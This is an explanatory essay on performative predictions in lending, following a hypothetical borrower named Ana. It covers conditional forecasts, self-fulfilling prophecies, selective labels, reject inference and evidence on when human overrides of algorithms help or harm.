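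Suppose the observer calculates that Ana will choose to miss her March payment. If he keeps this to himself, he may be right. If he tells her and she believes him, her brain is no longer in the state he based the calculation on, so the prediction may no longer be correct. He could look for a different prediction that will be correct once she believes it, as in the fixed-point argument. But that prediction would be based on the brain state she would have if she believed it, so she could reject it without making a mistake. MacKay concluded that no such prediction has an unconditional claim to her agreement, even if her brain is completely predictable.

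His argument works only if believing the prediction affects the outcome. If people like Ana default 24 per cent of the time whether or not they believe the forecast, she can't use his argument to reject 0.24. Her belief could plausibly affect whether she pays an instalment before spending the money elsewhere, but it is unlikely to affect whether her employer closes.

The lender can also use a forecast it doesn't share with Ana without contradicting this argument. Like the earlier argument about her resolve to repay, it gives her a reason to see her own choice differently than an outside observer does. The lender could test whether seeing the forecast affects repayment by showing it to a random half of its borrowers and comparing default rates. If those who saw it defaulted more often, the lender would have a good reason to change how it tells people, even if the forecast was accurate for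 those who didn't see it.

### One forecast for each decision

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests making a separate forecast for each decision that might follow. Ana's forecast would be 0.12 with the cheap loan and 0.30 with the costly one. In the other example, it would be 0.10 with help and 0.30 without it. Each of these forecasts can be correct, so the lender no longer has to find a single number that comes true.

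Boeken and colleagues use the example of a COVID-19 forecast that leads officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the predicted cases. Forecasting cases both with and without distancing avoids the problem. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures under several scenarios for future pollution.

The solution depends on the forecast affecting the outcome only through the decision. Once we specify which loan Ana gets, her risk must be the same whatever forecast the lender issued:

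P(default | loan, forecast) = P(default | loan)

Boeken and colleagues call this forecast-invariance. They prove that if we know only which variables can influence which others, we can be sure a correct forecast exists if and only if the decision blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome.

Ana can then challenge the 0.12 and the 0.30 separately, using the results of borrowers who had each kind of loan. If both numbers are sound, she can still argue on grounds of cost and fairness that the lender should give her the cheap loan.

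Even after we specify the loan, Ana's risk may still depend on the forecast. She might lose heart when she hears it, or another lender might see it and cancel her credit card. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that conditioning on the interest rate could solve the pricing problem, but that it is harder to deal with customers who change their financial behaviour to get a better score. If people open or close accounts only to raise their scores, the patterns the model learned from earlier borrowers may no longer hold.

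The two numbers can also be difficult to estimate. If the lender has given cheap loans only to people it considered safe, their low default rate could be due to who they were rather than the interest rate. The lender needs to compare similar people who got different loans, ideally assigned at random. If nobody like Ana ever got a cheap loan, the lender has no outcomes to test the 0.12 against.

Conditional forecasts also don't guarantee that the forecaster will be honest. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work. A version for borrowers might involve two debt-advice programmes that succeed with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25. The lender hires a company to forecast each programme's chance of success, chooses the one with the higher forecast, and pays the company more the smaller its squared error. If the company is honest, the lender chooses the first programme and the expected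 error is 0.25. If the company falsely gives the first programme 0.20, the lender chooses the second and doesn't discover the lie, because nobody uses the first. The honest forecast of 0.25 for the second programme has an expected error of only about 0.19, so the company can expect to be paid more for lying.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. They suggest rewarding the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a bonus for accuracy too small to make a worse decision worthwhile. Setting the bonus requires knowing roughly how much better the best decision is than the others.

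Their other solution removes the reward for predictable outcomes. The expected squared error is the sum of (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the true rate, and q(1 − q), which is lower for outcomes that are easier to predict. The lender should score only the first part, which it can estimate from at least two outcomes for each decision. The company would then gain nothing by steering the lender to the second programme, but it would also lose nothing by doing so unless the lender sometimes used the first programme and could check the forecast for it.

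### Accurate models that do harm

A model's accuracy after an institution starts using it can mislead people about its effects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

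Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. If radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group, but only 20 of the second survive without it, the new policy leads to 20 more deaths over that period.

The model nevertheless appears to improve. In this example its AUC, a common measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference between the groups is now larger. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

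A calibration check would reveal a change, since the model predicted 40 per cent survival for the second group and only 20 per cent survived. But it wouldn't show whether the change was good or bad. In the loan example with help, a model that forecasts a 0.30 chance of default without help will look badly calibrated afterwards, because only 10 per cent of the people the lender helps default. An auditor might conclude that these people had been safe all along and that the lender could stop helping them.

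van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after an institution starts using it, it has had no effect on outcomes. Either it didn't change anyone's treatment, or it changed treatment only where this made no difference. The theorem assumes a simple case in which everyone previously received the same treatment, or nobody did, and the new policy depends on one yes-or-no feature.

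It also compares the model only with the policy that came before it. If Ana's lender had always given people like her the costly loan, a forecast of 0.30 would be calibrated before and after the lender adopted the model. The model would have changed nothing, but these borrowers would still default more often than they would on cheap loans.

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could keep or improve their AUC even when treatment effects were not unusually strong. They recommend judging a model by what happens to patients, ideally by giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. A lender could likewise give the model to randomly chosen branches and compare their default rates with those of the other branches.

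*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which a prediction changes how the predicted outcome comes about but not the outcome itself. For example, doctors might withdraw treatment because they expect a patient to die, and she then dies, although she would have died with treatment too. The prediction did no harm in her case, but her death doesn't show that it was right, since nobody saw what would have happened with treatment.

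This also makes it hard to notice when a prediction has gone out of date. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, an artificial lung treatment, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital wouldn't find out, because it would no longer be giving such patients the treatment.

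### Learning from people who react to the forecast

A lender might try a corrected forecast on a small group before using it for everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such a trial can show when people's outcomes depend on the forecasts. In the worst case, people in the trial group respond in ways that make the forecasts come true, while the wider population responds in ways that make them wrong. The model then looks best on the people whose results are the most misleading guide to everyone else's.

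Their example is an employment service that offers job training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The training helps some of them find work, which changes the data the service uses to train its next model. Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on how much worse a model might perform on the whole population than on the sample. Using German labour market records from 1975 to 2017, they show that these limits become looser as the service assigns more people to training. They call this a fundamental trade-off between changing a population and learning about it.

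The limits describe the worst case, so a looser limit doesn't mean that the model has become less accurate. Rodemann and colleagues also find that retraining on data already affected by the forecasts can improve the guarantees. Ana's lender should record who received help, because otherwise it can't tell whether a low default rate means that the borrowers were safe or that the help worked.

### Should anyone make forecasts about people?

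The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions about people are often exercises of power presented as knowledge, in *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, a summary of her 2026 book *Prophecy*. A weather forecast doesn't affect the rain, but she says social predictions tend to "bend reality toward them" by changing what people expect. In her view, when predictions about people become more accurate, it is because someone is determining what those people will do. Her extreme example is a prisoner. Anyone can predict where a prisoner will be tomorrow, because someone has locked the cell.

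The costly loan fits this description well. The lender forecasts that 30 per cent of a group of borrowers will default, charges the whole group more, and then treats the defaults as evidence that it was right. Ana has little chance to disprove the forecast because the lender chose the terms on which she must repay. Véliz recommends treating predictions as invitations to defy them, but defying this one won't lower Ana's instalments.

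Véliz's general claim about accuracy is too strong, though. A forecaster who learns that Ana has always paid her rent on time can make a better prediction without controlling what she does. Social predictions can also push people away from the predicted outcome. Véliz herself describes how Muhammad Ali's prediction of an easy win over Joe Frazier in 1971 motivated Frazier to fight harder and beat him.

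Many institutions make forecasts because they hope to prevent what they predict. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra support. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of hospitals that predict which patients are likely to be readmitted and arrange follow-up care. If the care works, the patients stay well and the original predictions look wrong.

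Without forecasts, it can be hard to direct help to the people who need it. Suppose that one borrower in ten has a 0.30 risk of default, which help would reduce to 0.10, and the rest have a risk of 0.05. The lender earns 1 unit if a borrower repays and loses 4 if the borrower defaults, so preventing a default is worth 5 units. Helping a high-risk borrower is therefore worth 1 unit on average, and helping a low-risk borrower is worth at most 0.25. If help costs 0.5 units per person, the lender gains by helping only the high-risk group but loses money by helping everyone. If it had to choose between helping everyone and helping nobody, it would help nobody.

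High risk doesn't always mean that help will work, however. In the cancer example, the hospital assumed that the patients with the best prospects should have the treatment, and it was wrong about who benefited. A job centre could also be wrong to assume the opposite, that people with the worst prospects will gain most from training. Conditional forecasts, which show how much help would lower a person's risk, should guide these decisions.

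Fybish and Susnjak report a similar disagreement among researchers about whether to welcome a forecast's effects or counteract them. They cite the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds neither approach satisfactory. Welcoming the effects may let the modellers' values undermine the model's credibility, while counteracting them may lose real benefits. Conditional forecasts avoid part of this problem by separating the estimate of what help would do from the decision to give it.

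When a high forecast brings help, people also have a reason to dispute a low one. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra care might exaggerate her symptoms. A borrower with a forecast of 0.18 might complain that it is too low, because at 0.21 she would get a payment plan. The lender would have to take her evidence as seriously as Ana's, even though she is asking it to expect more defaults.

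## Checking later whether the correction was right

Suppose the lender accepts Ana's job contract as evidence, lowers her forecast from 0.24 to 0.11 and gives her a loan. A year later it will know whether she repaid, but her outcome alone can't show whether the correction was right. The lender can check whether its corrections are generally good by looking at the outcomes of everyone whose forecast it corrected, but only if it kept the right records.

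### What the lender should write down

On the day it decides a dispute, the lender should record the old forecast, the new one, the reason for the change, the event being forecast, and the deadline for that event. For Ana, the event might be 90 days without a payment, and the deadline might be 12 months after the loan starts. The lender should also record the terms of the loan, since these can affect whether she defaults. It should keep the same record for disputes it rejects.

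Both the prediction and the correction need a number and a date if they are to be checked later. If an officer changes Ana's file from "high risk" to "medium risk" without saying what default rate "medium" stands for, no default rate can show that the change was a mistake. If the prediction has no date and Ana hasn't defaulted after a year, whoever called her high risk can reply that she still might.

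*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to make each loan and on what terms, then a loan officer decides and must write down why. Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about applicants it refuses. This protects those applicants, but it also means that nobody can check later whether the company was right to refuse them.

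### Scoring corrections as a group

Suppose the lender has corrected 100 forecasts from 0.24 to 0.12, made all 100 loans, and waited a year. The expected number of defaults is 24 if the old forecasts were right and 12 if the new ones were. The standard deviation is about 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the expected counts are roughly three standard deviations apart. Testing smaller corrections takes many more outcomes.

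| Correction | Outcomes needed for three standard errors | Time to collect them at 10 corrections a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 to 0.12 | about 100 | 10 months |
| 0.24 to 0.15 | about 170 | 17 months |
| 0.24 to 0.18 | about 410 | 3½ years |
| 0.24 to 0.21 | about 1,750 | 14½ years |

The lender must then wait another 12 months for the last loans to finish. It can realistically check large corrections, but it will probably have replaced its model before it can check the smallest ones.

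Squared error gives a simple way to decide which forecast did better. For a borrower with outcome y, the correction reduces the squared error by

(0.24 − y)² − (0.12 − y)² = 0.12 × (0.36 − 2y)

On average, this is positive if fewer than 18 per cent of the borrowers default. With 100 outcomes, 17 or fewer defaults would therefore favour the corrections. Even if 0.24 were right, a count that low would happen about 6 per cent of the time.

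A recession can make many borrowers default at once, so the lender should also compare the corrected borrowers with those the model itself scored at 0.12 in the same months. If both groups default at 24 per cent, the economy is a more likely explanation than errors in the corrections.

The total number of defaults can also match the forecast when some of the corrections were bad. Suppose the lender forecast 12 defaults among 100 borrowers whose predictions it had corrected, and 12 defaulted. It had corrected 60 of the predictions because the borrower showed a job contract, and 3 of those borrowers (5 per cent) defaulted. It had corrected the other 40 because the borrower made a good impression on the loan officer, and 9 of those (22.5 per cent) defaulted. The contracts were even better evidence than the lender thought, while the officer's impressions may have been worth nothing. The lender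 can discover this only if it recorded its reason for each correction.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Everyone in this test got a loan, but a lender that rejects a dispute and refuses the applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. It can therefore find out that it granted too many disputes, but not that it granted too few.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions select whose outcomes ("labels") anyone can see. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two ways of understanding a missing outcome. It may exist but be hidden, as when a patient has a disease that nobody tests for, or it may never exist, as when an applicant is refused a loan and so can't default on it. In the second case, any check of the claim that the applicant would have repaid has to rely on other people's loans.

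Judging a model only by the applicants it accepted can be very misleading. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied small loans in Spain from the lender Monedo. Among 39,579 accepted applicants, 39 per cent were bad risks, meaning they fell at least three months behind on repayments. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applicants at random, and 66 per cent of those were bad risks. In the paper's simulations, the estimated share of bad risks among the people a model would accept was about 1 per cent when based only on the outcomes of accepted applicants. The true share was about 21 per cent.

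The Monedo figures also allow a rough estimate of how many refused applicants would have been bad risks. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's past acceptance rate at 20 to 40 per cent. If 66 per cent of all applicants and 39 per cent of accepted ones were bad risks, then between 73 and 84 per cent of refused applicants would have been. Refused applicants were therefore riskier, as the model predicted, but roughly one in five would still have been a good risk.

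Retraining can make the problem worse, especially when the forecasts also affect outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which everyone the model accepts has a good outcome. Retraining on only those people raises the model's parameter to the highest value allowed, because the data contain no failures to keep it lower.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have done

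Credit companies often try to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice they call reject inference. The simplest method is to count every refused applicant as a default. Other methods use a model trained on accepted applicants to guess the outcomes of refused ones, or give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble those who were refused.

Many of these methods assume that, among people with the same record, acceptance has nothing to do with whether they would repay:

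P(accepted | record, outcome) = P(accepted | record)

This assumption holds if the lender follows its model mechanically, but not if loan officers override the model using information that isn't in the record. Suppose officers accept people at 0.24 who show a job contract and refuse those who don't, but nobody records the contracts. The accepted borrowers will default less often than refused applicants with the same file would have, so a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of everyone else at 0.24. If the lender adds the contracts to its records, the assumption can hold again.

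When the decision-maker saw information that isn't in the record, the data may give only a range of answers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for certain measures of a model's performance. To get a single figure, it assumes that the record explains who was selected and that everyone had some chance of selection. Ana's lender violates the second assumption if it refuses everyone above 0.20.

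Even good guesses about refused applicants improve a model only slightly. Kozodoi and colleagues compared models by the share of bad risks among the applicants each model rated safest. The share was 23.9 per cent when they ignored refused applicants, 31.4 per cent when they counted them all as bad, and 22.1 per cent with their own method, which guesses outcomes only for refused applicants with especially high or low scores. Including refused applicants helped more in estimating how well an existing model worked. Estimates of a model's AUC were off by about 0.01 with refused applicants and by 0.12 without them.

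A lender can also look up how refused applicants repaid other debts. *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models* (Barakova, Glennon and Palvia) examines this practice using US credit bureau records and finds that ignoring refused applicants significantly affects a model's accuracy. If Ana's lender had refused her and she had borrowed elsewhere, her repayment record there would be evidence. But the other loan might be smaller or cheaper, and applicants whom every lender refused would still be missing from the data.

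### Comparing lenient and strict officers

Suppose a lender assigns disputes to three officers at random. If some officers grant more disputes than others, the lender can use the difference to estimate the data it is missing.

| Officer | Disputes granted | Defaults among those granted | Implied defaults among those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Moderate | 70% | 12% | 22% |
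| Lenient | 90% | 14% | 24% |

Defaults rise by 2 percentage points for every extra 20 points of disputes granted. If that trend continues, an officer who granted every dispute would see 15 per cent default. Because the lender assigned the disputes at random, each officer's applicants should have the same overall rate. The strict officer granted half her disputes, and 10 per cent of those borrowers defaulted, which accounts for 5 of the 15 points. The half she refused must account for the other 10, so 20 per cent of them would have defaulted. The lender breaks even at that rate, so refusing them cost it nothing, but 80 per cent of them were denied loans they would have repaid.

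Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used this method to study bail in a large US city. Defendants arrested at about the same time and place came before different judges more or less at random, and the judges' release rates ranged from about 70 to 95 per cent. The researchers extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who released everyone, and estimated that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again.

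The method depends on that last step because no judge in the main comparison released everyone. A more flexible curve gave 13.5 per cent instead of 14.7. The method also requires that officers affect the outcome only by granting or refusing loans. If lenient officers also offered cheaper loans, that alone would make their borrowers default less often. Without such a comparison, the data can be almost useless. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that all the jailed defendants would have behaved well, and then that none would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

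### Approving some refusals at random

The most reliable remedy is to lend to a few people the lender would normally refuse, chosen by lottery. The lender can then observe directly how such people repay. It doesn't have to assume anything about what officers knew, provided the officers can't interfere with the draw.

Testing a disputed prediction can cost little when the disagreement is large. Suppose the lender gives loans to 100 randomly chosen applicants whose predicted default risk is 0.24 but who claim it should be 0.12. If the lender is right, it earns 76 units on repaid loans and loses 96 on defaults, for a net loss of 20. If the applicants are right, it earns 88 and loses 48, for a net gain of 40, and discovers a group of profitable customers. Testing 0.24 against 0.21 would take about 1,750 loans and lose money either way. The result also wouldn't change the lender's decisions, because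 it refuses people at both figures.

The lender could save money by approving the refused applicants it would learn most from. *Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021) tests ways of choosing them, weighing the cost of risky loans against later improvements in the model. Such a sample isn't representative, but the lender can correct for this if it sets each person's chance of selection beforehand. If it approves one in 10 refused applicants at 0.24 and one in 50 at 0.40, it should count each outcome in the first group 10 times and each in the second 50 times.

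Applicants who lose the lottery are no worse off, since the lender would have refused them anyway, though treating identical applicants differently may seem unfair. The stronger objection is that, if 0.24 is right, about 24 of the 100 winners will default and end up with a debt they can't pay and a damaged credit record, partly so that the lender can learn from the outcomes.

In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman tested whether such borrowers gain overall. Loan officers at a South African lender approved randomly selected applicants from among those it had narrowly refused. The loans cost 200 per cent a year, but they found significant net benefits for the borrowers. This result applies to people close to the threshold and doesn't justify lending to someone at 0.60.

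Keeping test loans small limits the harm. In a trial of digital loans that Innovations for Poverty Action describes, the lender automatically approved half of the applicants, whatever their credit score, and offered successful applicants between about $3 and $36 at first. But someone who repays $30 might still default on $3,000, so a lender that makes only very small test loans learns less about the loans people are disputing.

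### Do human overrides improve accuracy?

The bail study is the most direct evidence on this question, though its decisions date from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention in 37,855 cases, and 62 judges overrode it in 18 per cent of them. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look better merely for jailing more people.

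About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, and 69 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

The good judges made better use of information that the algorithm lacked, but they didn't override it less often. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, calls the evidence about what good judges do suggestive, because the sample of judges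 was small.

These judges usually decided before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. Their record is a reason not to override a forecast on a hunch, but it doesn't show what happens when someone like Ana brings new evidence.

The Chinese lending study is closer to her case, because loan officers there interview each applicant for about half an hour. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The loans made an average profit of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI model's recommendations. Officers added more value when they noted facts such as family support or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower or worked at peak hours. In about 43 per cent of cases, their changes lowered the loan's value.

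This doesn't show that the officers predicted default better than the model. Most of the difference in profit came from loan size, and the researchers had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the model's terms. There were too few real losses to test whether the officers prevented any.

The same study hints at what happens when an institution starts checking. In July 2024, the company began assessing officers partly on the default rate of their recent loans. Officers then made better use of what they learned in interviews, and favouritism and sales targets did less damage. But tiredness and distrust of the model did more damage, perhaps because of the added pressure.

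Experiments suggest that it helps to show people where a model is likely to be wrong. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment with people who evaluate loan applications. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that some evaluators could see the main factors behind each of the model's recommendations. They didn't disagree with the model much more often than the other evaluators, but they chose better cases to disagree on, typically ones in which its reasons seemed to contradict each other. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the model too much.

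An older experiment, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), also found benefits only in certain cases. It let a randomly chosen half of 428 companies that sell to other businesses on credit adjust computer-generated credit limits. Their customers' credit risk fell overall, but the improvement came entirely from customers that were private firms with no public accounts or social media, about which the model had little information. Where companies were competing for the same customers, the adjustments increased credit risk.

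The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in a US county where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children in those families, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

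The trial largely avoids selective labels, because hospitals record a child's injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family. A lender has no comparable record for people it refuses. But the trial tested the effect of adding a score to human judgement, not whether people should overrule a score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, but no group in the trial relied only on the score.

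Overrides seem to help when people have relevant information that the model lacks, and to do harm when people reweigh information it already has or react to something irrelevant. A job contract could help. An officer's feeling that Ana seems reliable might help too, but the lender should check that officer's past record before relying on that feeling. Past results are informative, since judges in the bail study who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half.

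### Who disputes and who doesn't

Everything the lender learns from disputes comes from people who chose to complain, and they aren't typical. In 2021 the CFPB found that disputes were far more common on the credit reports of younger people, people with low scores, and people in mostly Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues report on credit report disputes* (2021) lists two explanations the CFPB offered for why people with low scores dispute more. They may have more errors in their files, or lenders may refuse them more often, which prompts them to check their reports.

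People may also know things about their own risk. Suppose the lender forecasts a default risk of 0.24 for each of 1,000 applicants, but 500 have a risk of 0.12 and 500 a risk of 0.36, so the forecast is right on average. If 40 per cent of the safer group and 10 per cent of the riskier group dispute it, about 17 per cent of the 250 disputers would default, compared with 26 per cent of the other 750. A lender that looked only at disputers would conclude that 0.24 was too high, and it would lose money if it lowered the forecast for everyone. The bias could also go the other way if the people in most financial trouble were the most determined to get a loan.

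Complaints come almost entirely from people whose forecasts seem too high. Someone who gets a loan because the model puts her risk of default at 0.10 has no reason to object, even if her risk is really 0.30. If the lender retrains the model using only corrections that people asked for, it will remove errors that raise forecasts and keep those that lower them, so the model's forecasts will gradually become too low.

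Correcting only the files of people who complain can even hurt those who don't. For example, a lender might train a model on 2,000 past borrowers with an unpaid debt on file, half from a group that often disputes errors and half from a group that seldom does. In each group, 200 debts belong to somebody else. As in the earlier retraining example, 35 per cent of real debtors default and 15 per cent of those wrongly listed do, so the model learns a default rate of 31 per cent for this entry. The first group then gets 150 false debts removed and the second only 20. After retraining, the rate for the entry rises to 32.5 per cent. New applicants with a false debt they haven't noticed now get a higher default forecast because other people had theirs removed.

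To limit this bias, the lender can check a random sample of files that nobody has disputed. If it finds false debts in 5 per cent of them, it knows that the problem extends beyond the people who complained. It can also look for errors that made forecasts too low, which disputes will almost never reveal.

### Checks that need no outcome

A lender can find some faults in how it handles disputes long before any loan is due by comparing its decisions on similar evidence. If two applicants at 0.24 both showed a confirmed job contract and only one got a correction, at least one of them has reason to complain, regardless of who repays. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research on a bail reform in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to replace the recommended conditions with harsher ones for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. That difference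 is a reason to investigate even if nobody knows which defendants would have come to court. But consistency doesn't show that a decision is right, since a lender that ignored every contract would also be consistent.

The reasons that officers record can also help the lender identify unreliable kinds of evidence early. Suppose the lender discovers within three months that some jobs didn't exist, and has to reverse 4 of 100 corrections based on contracts that an employer confirmed and 30 of 100 based on contracts that nobody checked. It can stop accepting unchecked contracts without waiting to see who defaults. This works only if it re-examines a random selection of corrections. If it re-examines only suspicious-looking ones, the reversal rates will partly depend on which corrections it chose.

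Another check is to give the same disputes to two reviewers who can't see each other's answers. Suppose each grants 30 per cent of the disputes and they agree on 79 per cent. They would agree on 58 per cent by chance alone (0.3² + 0.7²), so they achieved half of the possible improvement over chance, (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58). Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa. A value near zero would mean that Ana's result depended mostly on who read her file. A high value is less informative, because two reviewers can share a prejudice.

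Medical researchers have used expert opinion in place of outcomes that nobody can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose potential for recovery can be observed only under some treatment decisions. It tests models against real outcomes where they are available and against experts' guesses where they aren't, allowing for errors in the guesses. A lender could similarly ask experienced loan officers to estimate the default risk of refused applicants. It could first test the officers on old loans with the results hidden, then give less weight to those who guessed badly.

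Reviewers may also miss the worst mistakes. The same 2026 paper on human experts cites an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. To test its own reviewers for this, the lender can slip in invented files with a known fault, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else, and count how many they catch. It can check these decisions on the day of the review because it already knows the right answers.
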